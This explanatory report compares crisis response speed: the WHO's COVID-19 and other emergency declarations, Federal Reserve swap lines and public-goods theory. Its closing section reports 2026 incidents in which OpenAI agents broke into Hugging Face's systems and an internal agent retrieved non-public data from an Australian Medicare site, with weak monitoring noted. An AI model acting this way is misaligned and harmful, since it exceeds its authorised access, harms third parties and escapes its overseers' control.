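The negotiators missed their first deadline, the World Health Assembly of May 2026. In a WHO statement that month, Tedros asked them to continue "with a sense of urgency" (Africa Global Village, *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*, 2026). They had not agreed by July, and in September they were still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential" and which laboratories and databases should take part. Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026), written for the Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of developing countries, reports that some delegations saw no reason to rush because so much was at stake.

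After another meeting in November, member states said they still intended to finish the annex in time for the May 2027 Assembly, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). If the Assembly approves the annex then, governments can begin to sign the agreement, and 60 must ratify it before it takes effect.

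## Why was COVID-19 declared an emergency only on 30 January 2020, and did the delay matter?

The Director-General declared COVID-19 an international emergency 30 days after the WHO first learned of the cluster of cases in Wuhan. Another 41 days passed before he called it a pandemic, a word that had no legal effect at the time. The Emergency Committee's indecision accounts for only eight of those 71 days, from its first meeting on 22 January to the declaration. The WHO spent the three weeks before that meeting collecting evidence, and most governments did little in response to the declaration for about six weeks.

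### Three weeks of collecting evidence

*COVID-19: Make it the Last Pandemic* (Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, 2021) gives the fullest chronology. Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia, and Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, led the review, which WHO member states had requested.

On 30 December 2019, Wuhan's health commission sent two urgent notices to the city's hospitals about pneumonia of unknown origin. A Chinese business publication reported one of them the next morning. The WHO learned of the cases that day in three ways, none of which was a notification from China's national government. Taiwan's disease control agency emailed to ask about the press reports. A monitoring system picked up a machine translation of the article on ProMED, a website that tracks outbreaks. The WHO's office in China also saw a public bulletin from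 the Wuhan commission describing 27 cases.

| Date | Event | Days since 31 December |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | The WHO learns of the cluster | 0 |
| 3 January 2020 | The WHO asks China for verification, and China describes 44 cases | 3 |
| 5 January | The WHO alerts all governments | 5 |
| 11 January | Scientists publish the virus's genetic sequence | 11 |
| 13 January | Thailand confirms the first case outside China | 13 |
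| 20 January | Chinese experts confirm that the virus is spreading between people | 20 |
| 22–23 January | The Emergency Committee meets and cannot agree | 22–23 |
| 30 January | The Director-General declares a PHEIC | 30 |
| 11 March | The WHO uses the word "pandemic" | 71 |

The WHO passed on the news within days, but its early messages about the danger were mixed. On 14 January its technical lead told reporters that there might already have been limited spread between people. Later that day the WHO posted on Twitter that the Chinese authorities had found no clear evidence of such spread. According to UN News' *World health experts will meet Thursday to assess COVID-19 pandemic* (2020), Tedros, the Director-General, later defended the tweet as normal practice, saying that the WHO publishes what countries report "as is".

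The panel thought the WHO should have gone further and told governments to assume that the virus was spreading between people, as respiratory viruses usually do, until the evidence showed otherwise. The WHO could have given that advice without declaring an emergency. A laboratory in Wuhan had sequenced nearly the whole genome by 2 January, nine days before a sequence became public, and that delay was also unrelated to the Emergency Committee.

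### What divided the committee

The committee had 15 members from 13 countries, including China, and met by teleconference for just under eight hours over two days. Its vote on the first day was tied, the first known tie in such a committee, according to *The Declaration of a Public Health Emergency of International Concern* (Eccleston-Turner, 2020). Didier Houssin, the chair, told reporters that half the members wanted a declaration because cases were rising and the outbreak was changing. *Neither severity, source nor extent of virus' transmission completely known yet* (Down To Earth, 2020) quotes him as saying that the others thought it was too early because there were few cases abroad and China's efforts were going in the right direction.

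By the second day China had reported 557 confirmed cases, a quarter of them severe, and 17 deaths. An early estimate was that each patient infected between 1.4 and 2.5 others, and an outbreak grows when that number is above one. But nobody knew the source of the virus or how far it had spread. Doctors test the sickest patients first, so the share of confirmed cases that were severe was a poor guide to how dangerous an ordinary infection was. Healio's *WHO delays decision on declaring an emergency over Wuhan coronavirus* (2020) quotes Tedros as saying after the first day, "We need more information." The committee asked China to keep sharing full data on every case and recommended an international mission to investigate.

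Only four cases had appeared outside mainland China, all apparently in people who had been to the affected region. Eccleston-Turner thinks some members concluded that travellers carrying the virus abroad did not count as "international spread" unless they infected others there. He argues that this misreads the treaty, which requires only a risk to other states. The treaty's wording supports him, but his main example is weak. He writes that the WHO declared polio an emergency in 2014 without any cross-border transmission, while *Public Health Emergency of International Concern (PHEIC) has Declared Twice in 2014* attributes that declaration to the international spread of the virus.

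WHO's *Statement on the meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2020) also records that several members thought it too early to declare a PHEIC "given its restrictive and binary nature". The Director-General could issue the highest alert or none. The committee asked the WHO to consider an intermediate level that would better reflect how severe an outbreak was. When governments amended the regulations in 2024, they added a level above the PHEIC rather than an intermediate one.

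The word "restrictive" may also show that members feared travel bans. The regulations aim to avoid unnecessary interference with travel and trade, and governments had still imposed restrictions after earlier declarations. Nothing in the statement shows that this fear decided anyone's vote, so this reading is plausible but unproven. Concern for China's feelings may also have played a part, but that is unproven too. Tedros evidently expected some people to see the declaration as a criticism of China, because he said when he made it that it was "not a vote of no confidence in China" (Ravelo, 2020, *WHO declares coronavirus outbreak a global public health emergency*).

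Houssin summed up the committee's advice as "Now is not the time", according to Health Policy Watch's *Wuhan, China Goes On Lockdown*. Eccleston-Turner calls this bizarre because the committee's job was to say whether the event met the legal definition, which does not include timing. He believes the outbreak already met it. The Independent Panel later said the outbreak was "likely" to have met the criteria by 22 January.

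### Tedros did not have to wait

The Director-General could have declared an emergency despite the committee's split, because the decision was his. But Youngmee Jee, a Korean member of the committee, wrote in *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak* (2020) that a declaration requires the members' consensus, and gave this as the reason there was none at the first meeting. The treaty has no such rule, but if members and officials believed it did, that belief could have delayed a decision as much as a real rule would.

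If China had agreed that the outbreak was an emergency, Tedros could have declared one first and consulted the committee only about recommendations. Without China's agreement, he could still have declared one after hearing the committee, even if its members were divided.

By 30 January the evidence had changed. Confirmed cases had risen from 557 to 7,818 in a week, though part of the increase came from more testing. The virus had begun spreading between people outside China, and cases had appeared in five of the WHO's six regions. The WHO counted 82 cases abroad, and the Independent Panel counted 98. Tedros had also been to Beijing to meet China's leaders. This time the committee agreed that the outbreak was an emergency, and Tedros declared one the same day, citing the damage the virus might do in countries with weaker health systems.

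### What governments did with the alarm

The committee told governments on 30 January that it was "still possible to interrupt virus spread" if they detected cases early, isolated and treated patients, traced their contacts and promoted social distancing. Most governments did not take these steps at the time. The Independent Panel calls February 2020 "a lost month" and reports that a strikingly large number of countries took concerted action only in March, when the virus was already spreading widely or their hospitals were beginning to fill.

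The panel's first explanation is that many governments didn't understand the threat or know how to respond. Its second is that, while the consequences were uncertain, waiting seemed less damaging than acting. The second explanation would apply no matter how clear the warning was. A government that closes schools in February faces the disruption immediately and may never be able to prove that the closure was necessary, while a government that waits can hope to avoid the outbreak.

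Some governments took the same warning seriously, and a few began comprehensive measures before they had a confirmed case. The panel studied 28 countries in depth and found that China, New Zealand, South Korea, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam had tried to contain the virus aggressively. Several Asian governments had rebuilt their emergency systems, with clear chains of command, after the SARS epidemic of 2003. Countries that recognised the threat early and responded comprehensively fared much better, which shows that a government could act on what was known in January. The sample cannot show how much of the difference came from acting early, because the panel chose the 28 partly for their good, bad or middling death rates, and an island such as New Zealand can control arrivals more easily than most.

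The panel found that neither countries' official assessments of their preparedness nor the Global Health Security Index, an academic ranking, predicted how well they coped with COVID-19. The United States had the highest overall score on the index.

Many governments and companies limited travel, against the committee's advice. Hong Kong had already halved flights from mainland China, and several airlines had cut theirs. On 31 January the United States announced it would bar most foreign travellers who had recently been in China, and Australia followed the next day. The committee had argued that restrictions might not work and could divert resources from other measures, though it accepted that they could be useful temporarily in some places. When asked what the WHO could do about the airlines, Tedros said it would keep talking to them, but that some were cancelling flights because they had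 too few passengers.

Governments therefore adopted a measure the WHO had advised against and neglected the ones it had recommended, and the WHO could not compel them to follow its advice. A government can impose a travel ban with a single order, and it mainly affects foreigners and airlines, while contact tracing requires thousands of trained staff. If governments were choosing the measure that was easiest to impose, an earlier declaration might have led to earlier travel bans but not to more testing.

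Even a government that wanted to follow the advice might have lacked the supplies to do so. In early February Tedros warned of delays of four to six months for masks and protective suits. By March, according to the panel, manufacturers could meet only about 60% of the need. By April, 75 countries had restricted exports of medical supplies. No international stockpile was large enough to cover the shortage.

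On 11 March, when the WHO first used the word "pandemic", it had reports of 118,000 cases in 114 countries. Many governments acted soon afterwards, but by March they were also seeing patients in their own hospitals, so the timing cannot show how much the word influenced them. The panel thinks that governments had failed to understand that a PHEIC was already the highest alarm available. Jee, writing later that month, did not expect the word "pandemic" to change governments' responses much.

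### Would eight days have made a difference?

Helen Clark, who helped lead the panel, criticised the delay but doubted that it had been decisive. *World could have prevented COVID-19 catastrophe* quotes her as saying that, given how little countries did after the declaration, "we might still have ended up in the same place". A government that was going to wait until its own hospitals filled would not have acted sooner if the alarm had come on 22 January instead of 30 January. Tedros made a related argument in his own defence in April 2020, saying that the WHO had "sounded the alarm early", when there were just over 80 cases and no deaths outside China, and that the world had had time to prepare.

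The case that it mattered starts from how quickly an epidemic grows. If infections double every *d* days, then waiting eight days before taking effective measures multiplies the number of infections by:

Growth over eight days = 2^(8/*d*)

A country that acted on 30 January instead of 22 January would have had four times as many infections if they doubled every four days, and about two and a half times as many if they doubled every six. Contact tracers can follow 50 patients much more easily than 200. An alarm on 22 January would also have come a day before the Wuhan lockdown and three days before the Chinese New Year, when millions of people travel. The Conversation's *Too late, already bolted* argues for a faster WHO response and criticises the regulations for requiring the Director-General to meet conditions before acting. The panel's summary report likewise calls the notification and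 declaration procedures "much too slow" for a fast-moving respiratory virus.

This arithmetic applies only to governments that would have acted eight days sooner. The gain might have been real for the minority that were ready, but it would probably have been small for the larger group that did little until March, and those countries had many of the deaths. An earlier declaration could still have helped if it had changed what governments believed, for example by telling them to assume that the virus was spreading between people. But the panel's complaint that the WHO did not take that precaution applies to all of January, not only the last eight days.

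An earlier declaration might also have come with the same advice against travel restrictions, which Clark thought was wrong. In The Irish Times' *WHO and global leaders could have averted Covid calamity, experts say*, she says that faster and wider restrictions would have seriously slowed transmission. The article in The Conversation says the regulations prohibit such restrictions. That is inaccurate. The regulations discourage them, but a government may impose stricter measures if it can justify them. Restrictions would have given governments more time, but governments would still have had to use it. The United States restricted travel early and still had a very large epidemic.

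The eight days probably mattered less than either the weeks before them or the month after them. Johnson Sirleaf and Clark's panel also criticised the response in the earlier weeks, saying in its interim findings that local and national health authorities could have applied public health measures more forcefully in January (UN News, *Independent panel finds critical early failings in COVID-19 response*, 2021). PBS reports that this criticism was aimed at authorities in China. Stronger action there could have reduced the number of infected travellers, whether or not the WHO had declared an emergency.

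### How long other outbreaks waited

The WHO's COVID-19 declaration was quicker than most of its other emergency declarations. The delays below are only roughly comparable, because some are counted from a government's first report or announcement of the outbreak and others from laboratory confirmation.

| Outbreak | Start of the count | Declaration | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | 18 April 2009 | 25 April 2009 | 7 |
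| Ebola in West Africa | 23 March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 138 |
| Ebola in eastern Congo | 1 August 2018 | 17 July 2019 | 350 |
| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 | 30 |
| Mpox | 7 May 2022 | 23 July 2022 | 77 |
| Ebola in Congo and Uganda | 15 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 | 2 |

The table leaves out three other emergencies with no clear starting date. The WHO declared them over polio in 2014, Zika in February 2016 and mpox in August 2024. It declared the Zika emergency when doctors suspected the virus was causing birth defects. The African Union's health agency had declared its own continental emergency over mpox a day before the WHO did.

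The WHO first used its power to declare an international emergency over H1N1, a new strain of influenza often called swine flu. The Emergency Committee met within 48 hours of the decision to convene it, according to *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations*. The procedure can therefore move quickly when officials want it to. The virus proved milder than many had feared, and critics accused the WHO of overreacting.

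*Lack of Cultural Competency in International Aid Responses*, a paper on the Ebola outbreak in Liberia, argues that this experience made the WHO more hesitant in 2014. It holds that the West African epidemic met the legal test for an emergency in March and that waiting until August prolonged uncontrolled transmission and cost lives. The epidemic eventually caused more than 28,000 cases and 11,000 deaths (Kuppalli, 2024, *Ebola*). The delay probably did cost lives, because Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone needed outside help that arrived late. But the first known patient had fallen ill in December 2013, more than three months before officials identified the disease, and no declaration procedure can shorten the time it takes to identify an outbreak.

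The longest delay came in eastern Congo. The committee declined to recommend a declaration three times between October 2018 and June 2019. By the June decision the virus had reached Uganda, but the acting chair said that a declaration would bring little benefit and might lead to border closures that would damage Congo's economy. The committee changed its advice in July, after a case appeared in Goma, a city of more than a million people on the Rwandan border. Fear of restrictions was an explicit reason for waiting in this case, unlike in January 2020.

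In 2022, Tedros declared mpox an emergency although nine committee members opposed it and only six supported it, which showed that a Director-General could act when the committee was divided. The committee had been less opposed in January 2020, when Houssin reported an even split over COVID-19. Tedros may have acted differently on mpox partly because he had been criticised for waiting over COVID-19, though he also had more data on mpox.

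In May 2026 he went further and declared an emergency over Ebola before convening a committee, which WHO (2026) called a first. He had consulted the health ministers of Congo and Uganda, and the committee met two days later and agreed. According to WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), officials did not know how many people had the disease, and eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive. They took this as a sign that the outbreak was probably much larger than reported, and so as a reason to act, whereas the committee in January 2020 had treated missing data as a reason to wait. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the 2020 committee, because doctors already knew how deadly Ebola was, while the coronavirus was new.

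The declaration took only two days, but it didn't contain the outbreak, partly because the virus had been circulating unnoticed before anyone tested for it.

### Do committees apply the same test each time?

In a 2020 study of 66 committee statements about nine outbreaks, researchers found that committees often interpreted the three criteria for a PHEIC vaguely and applied them inconsistently. Many statements did not explain which criteria the outbreak had met. The researchers wanted standard guidelines and a clear justification for every decision.

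*How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?*, a later analysis of 101 statements, also found inconsistency. It covers outbreaks that were declared emergencies and others that never were, such as Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) and the 2016 yellow fever outbreak. But since COVID-19, committees have issued more detailed statements and explained more carefully how they applied the three criteria.

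The WHO is not alone in this. When the African Union's health agency declared its mpox emergency in 2024, 15 of the 20 members of its advisory group took part in the decision. They reportedly considered factors including severity, vaccine availability, public concern and politics. *From PHEIC to PHECs* objects that the agency has not disclosed how the group weighed them or whether it voted.

Inconsistent reasons don't prove that the decisions were wrong. Ebola and influenza spread differently, each committee has different members, and terms such as "extraordinary" leave room for judgement. The WHO's committees meet in confidence, so researchers can compare only the reasons that members chose to publish. If a committee feared travel bans but wrote only about case numbers, it would look consistent in such a study.

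## Why could the Federal Reserve act alone when the WHO could not?

A foreign central bank can have dollars within a day or so of the Federal Reserve agreeing to lend, whereas an emergency declaration by the WHO's Director-General asks nearly 200 governments to act. To explain the difference, we have to consider both how quickly each institution decided and whether its decision brought help. Each institution's speed varied widely, even when its powers had barely changed. The Federal Reserve took 125 days to open its first lines in 2007 and ten days to open nine more in 2020. The WHO took 350 days to declare one Ebola emergency and two days to declare another.

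The Federal Reserve cannot act entirely alone, because a swap needs a foreign central bank to choose the borrowers and bear any losses on the loans. In the summer of 2007, according to *Bankers’ Trust*, officials at both the Federal Reserve and the ECB were reluctant to arrange one. On 18 September Ben Bernanke, the Federal Reserve's chair, told the FOMC about a plan he had discussed with Jean-Claude Trichet, the ECB's president, to auction dollars in the United States and Europe at the same time, but they did not announce it until December. Still, the Federal Reserve needs only one partner's consent for each line, and a partner that refuses delays help only for its own banks.

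### One committee or many governments

The simplest explanation is that one committee decides for the Federal Reserve, while each of the WHO's member states decides for itself. A state can tax or conscript citizens who would rather leave the work to others, but no international body has such powers, as the economist Scott Barrett explains in a chapter of *Cross-Cutting Issues* (International Task Force on Global Public Goods, 2006).

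This explains the response to a declaration but not the declaration itself. The Director-General makes that decision alone, whereas the FOMC has twelve voting seats. The number of people deciding hardly changed, so it also cannot explain why either institution was faster in some years than in others.

A single decision-maker doesn't guarantee action. In February 2020 each national government had authority over its own borders and public health service, and most of them waited. Several decision-makers can also act together without a treaty. In October 2008 the central banks of the United States, Canada, Britain, Sweden and the euro area jointly cut their main interest rates by half a percentage point, and the Swiss National Bank cut its rate too. Sahasrabuddhe, in *Bankers' Trust*, thinks the cut had a modest effect at best and that the swap lines mattered more.

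### Who owns the remedy

The Federal Reserve can create the dollars it lends, whereas the WHO can create neither money nor nurses, masks and hospital beds.

The ECB had nearly every advantage the Federal Reserve had except the ability to create dollars. It could decide quickly, saw the same market prices, and had a strong interest in rescuing Europe's banks. In August 2007 it promptly lent them euros, but it could not meet their need for dollars without the Federal Reserve. This is strong evidence that controlling the remedy matters separately from the quality of the institution.

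One actor can also supply a remedy in public health when that remedy is knowledge. The March of Dimes, an American charity, funded the research behind both polio vaccines, which health workers now use around the world. Once scientists published the coronavirus's genetic sequence in January 2020, any laboratory could use it. Vaccine doses are different, because a dose given to one person is not available to another. Wilkinson and colleagues describe how governments competed for COVID-19 vaccines despite their shared interest in controlling the disease.

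The Federal Reserve's ability to create dollars explains why its decision to lend brought immediate help, but not why the decision took so long in 2007, since it could have created the dollars that August. Swap lines also help only banks that are short of cash. They could do little for Iceland, whose banks owed far more than any line on offer would have covered.

### What the actor stood to gain

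Self-interest is another possible explanation. Barrett explains when one country will pay for something that benefits every country. Let *C* be the cost of supplying it, *B*₁ the benefit to the country that gains most, and *B*₂ to *B*ₙ the benefits to the others.

One country will probably supply it, or could, if: *B*₁ > *C*

Countries must share the cost if: *B*₁ < *C* < *B*₁ + *B*₂ + … + *B*ₙ

Suppose a project costs $10 billion and would bring the United States $15 billion in benefits. The United States would have reason to pay for all of it, even if other countries contributed nothing. If the United States gained only $8 billion and ten other countries gained $5 billion each, the project would be worth $58 billion to the world, but no country would pay for it alone.

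Swap lines easily meet the first condition. The Federal Reserve expects repayment with interest, so *C* is small, while the United States gains a great deal from preventing a panic in its own markets. The timing also fits, since the Federal Reserve moved slowly in 2007 but acted within days after Lehman's failure brought the panic to New York.

By the same reasoning, rich countries are likely to leave out those they gain little from helping. Barrett cites an estimate that only 10% of global research funds went to the diseases that cause 90% of the disease burden of the world's poorest people, because rich countries gain little from such research. The Federal Reserve favored large economies for similar reasons.

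Self-interest alone does not explain the difference, because governments also had a great deal to gain from stopping COVID-19 at home. But acting in February 2020 meant accepting immediate losses for an uncertain benefit. The Federal Reserve did not face that choice, because the swap lines would have cost it almost nothing if the panic had faded before any bank needed dollars. That low cost probably mattered as much as the large potential benefit.

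### How much each institution knew

The Federal Reserve can see a dollar shortage in market prices, while the WHO relies partly on what the affected government reports. During the 2003 SARS epidemic, Barrett writes, Chinese authorities kept the outbreak secret. This broke no international reporting rule, because the regulations then covered only plague, cholera and yellow fever.

By 2019 the WHO had much better sources and heard about the Wuhan cases within a day of the city's notices to its hospitals. Yet COVID-19 did far more damage than SARS, which suggests that early knowledge was not enough. The comparison is imperfect because SARS patients rarely infected others before they were visibly ill, which made that virus easier to contain.

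The WHO's record does not show that better information leads to faster declarations. The Emergency Committee advised against declaring an Ebola emergency three times in 2018–19 despite months of case reports, yet the Director-General declared one in 2026 with only eight confirmed cases in the worst-affected province.

The Federal Reserve also had worse information than its access to market prices suggests. In December 2007, shortly before the first swap lines opened, Vice Chair Donald Kohn told the FOMC that financial institutions were protecting themselves against "true Knightian uncertainty", a term named after the economist Frank Knight for uncertainty so deep that nobody can put odds on the outcomes. The Federal Reserve could act anyway because the banks that were short of dollars identified themselves by bidding for them. In an epidemic, people who don't know they are infected don't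 come forward, so health workers have to find them.

### Barrett's classes of problem

The explanations so far concern the institutions and the people who ran them. Barrett's work points instead to the problem they faced. A global public good is something that benefits people in every country, whether or not their country helped to provide it, and one country's use of it leaves no less for the others. This tempts each government to let others pay. Barrett, in *Why cooperate?*, a book published in 2007, divides these goods into classes according to whose effort they need:

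- A single-best-effort problem is solved for everyone once one capable state solves it. An example is building a missile system to deflect an asteroid.
- A weakest-link problem is solved only as well as the least capable or least willing state deals with it. Polio will not be eradicated while it survives in a single country.
- An aggregate-effort problem depends on the total of what all states do. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever a factory releases it.
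- A mutual-restraint problem requires states to refrain from something. Every country may gain if all of them ban the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but each would prefer to go on using some while the others stop.
- A coordination problem requires states to do the same thing, and they mostly want to. Gibraltar switched to driving on the right in 1929 to match Spain, and pilots and air traffic controllers use English as a common language.

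The classes overlap. Protecting the ozone layer calls for restraint, and its success also depends on total emissions.

Supplying dollars in a panic is close to a single-best-effort problem, because the Federal Reserve can provide enough by itself. The match isn't exact, because a swap line is not a public good: the Federal Reserve can refuse one, as it refused at least seven countries in 2008. The public good is a calmer dollar market, which also helps banks in the countries the Federal Reserve turned away.

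COVID-19 became a different class of problem as the virus spread. In the first days of January 2020, China might have been able to contain the outbreak at its source, which would have protected everyone. Once the virus was spreading in many countries, wiping it out would have been a weakest-link problem. Most governments tried only to reduce infections, which mainly protected their own people but also meant that fewer travellers carried the virus abroad. That was closer to an aggregate-effort problem. No single government could reduce infections on behalf of the rest, although New Zealand protected itself well for a time.

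The WHO's smallpox campaign is the best evidence that an international organisation can overcome a weakest-link problem. In 1967 smallpox still killed between 1.5 million and 2 million people. The campaign took about ten years and cost about $100 million in international aid. Barrett reports that the world has since saved about $1.35 billion a year, a return of 459 to 1 on that aid. This return excludes spending by the affected countries, which Barrett puts at two-thirds of the cost of eliminating the disease within their borders. Including it would lower the return to around 150 to 1.

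The WHO could not force any country to take part in the smallpox campaign either. But the campaign had a vaccine that gave long-lasting protection, ten years to work in and favourable incentives. If smallpox had survived in only one country, that country could have ended its own vaccination costs by eliminating the disease. Even so, the campaign nearly failed, and Barrett calls the voluntary contributions "miserly". In early 2020 governments had no COVID-19 vaccine and only weeks to act.

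Problems of the same class can have different outcomes. The ozone treaty and the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases both address aggregate-effort problems, yet the ozone treaty succeeded and Kyoto largely failed. Barrett credits the design of the ozone treaty, which imposed trade restrictions on countries that stayed out. In *Why Cooperate?*, a review of Barrett's book, Anomaly (2009) finds this explanation plausible but incomplete, because cheap substitutes existed for the ozone-destroying chemicals but not for fossil fuels.

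Anomaly also criticises Barrett for stretching the idea of a public good to cover human rights and bans on cloning. The idea of a problem that needs only one actor could be stretched in the same way, because anyone can look back at a success and say that one actor was enough. To avoid circular reasoning, the test should be who was known beforehand to be able to supply the remedy, not who did supply it. The Federal Reserve passes this test because its ability to create dollars was well known before 2007.

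### Kindleberger and the willing lender

A state that can solve a problem alone may not do so. The economic historian Charles Kindleberger made this argument about the Great Depression in *The World in Depression* (1973). *Hegemonic Stability Theory and Economic Analysis* (Eichengreen, 1996) summarises his view that the world economy was unstable between the wars because it lacked a dominant power "willing and able" to stabilise it. When money and goods move freely between countries, panic can too. With no world central bank, some state has to lend when private lenders will not.

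*Manias, Panics and Crashes* (Kindleberger and Bernstein, 2000) finds that international emergency lending has usually come from the world's leading financial centre, often with help from other countries. A crisis could pass "like a summer storm" when this lending was available, but the depression that followed a panic was long when it was not, as in 1873, 1890 and 1931.

This evidence has a weakness similar to that of the studies of the 2008 swap lines. Lenders may hold back because a crisis looks too severe, so a long depression could be a cause of the missing loans as well as a result. The Federal Reserve was also less able to lend in 1931, because it still had to exchange dollars for gold, which limited how many dollars it could safely create.

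Even so, Barrett's condition for supply by one country leaves out Kindleberger's point that officials can hesitate even when the gain exceeds the cost, as they did in the autumn of 2007. Officials also learn from earlier failures. Bernanke, who had studied the Great Depression as an academic, told Sahasrabuddhe that he had learned from it not to let the money supply collapse and to keep credit available. He thought central bankers should be cautious in normal times but often needed to be bold in a crisis.

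Kindleberger was interested in the Federal Reserve's swap lines from their start in the early 1960s, according to the Institute for New Economic Thinking, and they later became a version of the international lender he had wanted. Such a lender has no direct counterpart in an epidemic. A rich state can donate vaccines or send doctors, but it cannot isolate patients in another country or trace their contacts without that country's consent.

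### Chatham House's four conditions

Wilkinson and colleagues' study for Chatham House combines several of these explanations. Its four conditions for the success of the 2008 response are symmetric harm across the major economies, existing institutions, clear causes and concentrated authority. The study is based on desk research and interviews with experts. It covers three crises that were chosen because they differed in global impact, in how far countries' outcomes depended on one another, and in the style of response, which the study calls interventionist for the financial crisis, networked for the WannaCry ransomware and improvised for COVID-19. Wilkinson and colleagues first used the four conditions to describe the 2008 crisis alone, and then to explain the other two.

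The four conditions are therefore a reasonable hypothesis, but the study has not tested them on an independent set of cases. WannaCry, which the study counts as a domestic success, does not clearly meet all four. It struck at random, and no international institution was responsible for it. The study attributes the success to the technical experts who handled it and to the problem's narrow scope, which let them coordinate informally.

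Its reading of 2008 is also open to dispute. Sahasrabuddhe found that the leading central bankers disagreed about the causes of the crisis. Bernanke saw a set of connected dangers to banks and the wider economy. Trichet at first saw a one-off panic, and Mervyn King, governor of the Bank of England, saw a correction after years of excess and thought the others were overreacting. But they all knew how to respond, since central banks have lent in panics since the nineteenth century. Agreement on what to do may therefore matter more than agreement on causes. Health officials in January 2020 also knew the basic treatment for an outbreak, but that did not produce action against the virus.

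The claim about existing institutions is half right. The Federal Reserve and the ECB already existed, but they bypassed the IMF, the established route for emergency lending, and improvised the swap lines privately. Scholars disagree about how well the wider system worked. Daniel Drezner, whom Sahasrabuddhe cites, argues that global financial institutions responded quickly and robustly, while others say that the IMF had too little money and that the G20 did little to help it. The WHO also existed in 2020, with a binding treaty and a procedure for declaring emergencies, but Wilkinson and colleagues argue that it had no enforcement powers and that governments had already weakened it. That is a fair point, but it means that the condition is about an institution's powers and resources, not just its existence.

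How evenly the harm was spread doesn't explain the difference well either, because COVID-19 reached every major economy within weeks. It struck at different times and killed at different rates, but the financial crisis was uneven too. The dollar shortage of 2007 mainly affected European banks, and the four emerging economies that received swap lines in October 2008 did not immediately need them.

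Concentrated authority is the best-supported explanation, provided that it includes control over the remedy. Wilkinson and colleagues accept that people dispute how well the 2008 response worked, and they rely more on the reforms that followed, such as the Basel III rules on how much capital banks must hold. This also makes their study less useful for questions about speed. Their account of the response does not discuss the swap lines.

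### Scoring the explanations

Ownership of the remedy and the class of problem best explain why a decision by the Federal Reserve brought help and a declaration by the WHO often did not. These two factors are hard to separate. The dollar shortage needed only one actor because one institution issues dollars. Differences in speed seem to depend more on practice, how near the danger was to the people deciding, and what they feared would happen if they acted. The last column of the table shows whether each factor differed between an institution's slow and fast responses. The final three rows are Chatham House's conditions, except concentrated authority, which the first row covers.

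| Explanation | Federal Reserve, 2007–08 and 2020 | WHO, COVID-19 | Does it explain changes in speed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One body could decide | Yes | Yes for the declaration, no for the response | No |
| It owned the remedy | Yes, for a shortage of cash | No | No |
| Acting brought more gain than cost | Yes, especially once the panic reached New York | Unclear to many governments in February 2020 | Partly |
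| It had good information | Prices were public, but the causes were disputed | Poor in the first weeks | No |
| One actor's effort was enough | Yes, for a shortage of cash | Perhaps at the source in early January, not later | No |
| A capable state was willing to act for others | Yes, for chosen partners, after hesitation in 2007 | No state could do the work for the others | Yes, for the Federal Reserve |
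| The harm was symmetric | Partly | Partly | Partly, for the Federal Reserve |
| Institutions already existed | Partly in 2007, yes in 2020 | Yes, with little power or money | Partly, for the Federal Reserve |
| The causes were clear | Disputed, though the treatment was known | Origin disputed, though the basic measures were known | No |

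## How quickly did word of the 2026 AI incidents cross borders?

Much of the evidence about the AI incidents of 2026 was in the private records of the companies that built the models, whereas the price of borrowing dollars is public. Several of these companies found that their models had entered other organisations' computers during training or testing. The models were working as agents, which browse websites, run software and take many steps without a person approving each one. The incidents did far less damage than a bank panic or an epidemic, but they are the best measure so far of how long a warning takes to get from an AI developer to a foreign government.

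### Hugging Face found the attack but not the attacker

OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, over the weekend of 11 July. Hugging Face's investigators later reconstructed about 17,600 actions taken between 9 and 13 July. The agents were active inside the platform's systems for about two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It ended the attack two days later with help from a Chinese open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run), according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

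Hugging Face told the public about the intrusion on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the attack to "an autonomous AI agent system" but does not name the system's owner, because the company did not know who it was. Hugging Face had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

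OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the breach that same day, without realising that OpenAI itself was responsible. The software developer Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructed what happened next from a talk that OpenAI gave in August. On 19 July OpenAI traced an attack on its own internal systems and began cancelling the stolen credentials. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to help cancel some of the platform's credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them. OpenAI realised only then that the attacker was a group of its own agents. OpenAI (2026) announced this on 21 July, ten days after the attack.

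Hugging Face knew what the intruder had done, and OpenAI had the records that could identify it. They connected the two almost by accident, in a conversation about something else. OpenAI says it disclosed the incident the day after learning of it, so nearly all of its delay came before it knew. Some of that delay was probably avoidable. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI has admitted it did not monitor its agents in ways that its own researchers thought important.

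Hugging Face's public notice reached every country at once, so nobody needed a diplomatic channel to pass it on. The details took longer to come out. OpenAI gave its talk on 5 August and published a 37-page report on 26 August, the same day that two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked the two organisations to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. An OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website 18 days before that period.

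### Medicare: 83 days to an email

Services Australia runs Medicare, the country's universal health insurance programme, and has a website for statistics on medical services. Early on Friday 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into the site and retrieved public and non-public data. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. In November, the government tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that show who learned of this and when. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) turns them into a timeline.

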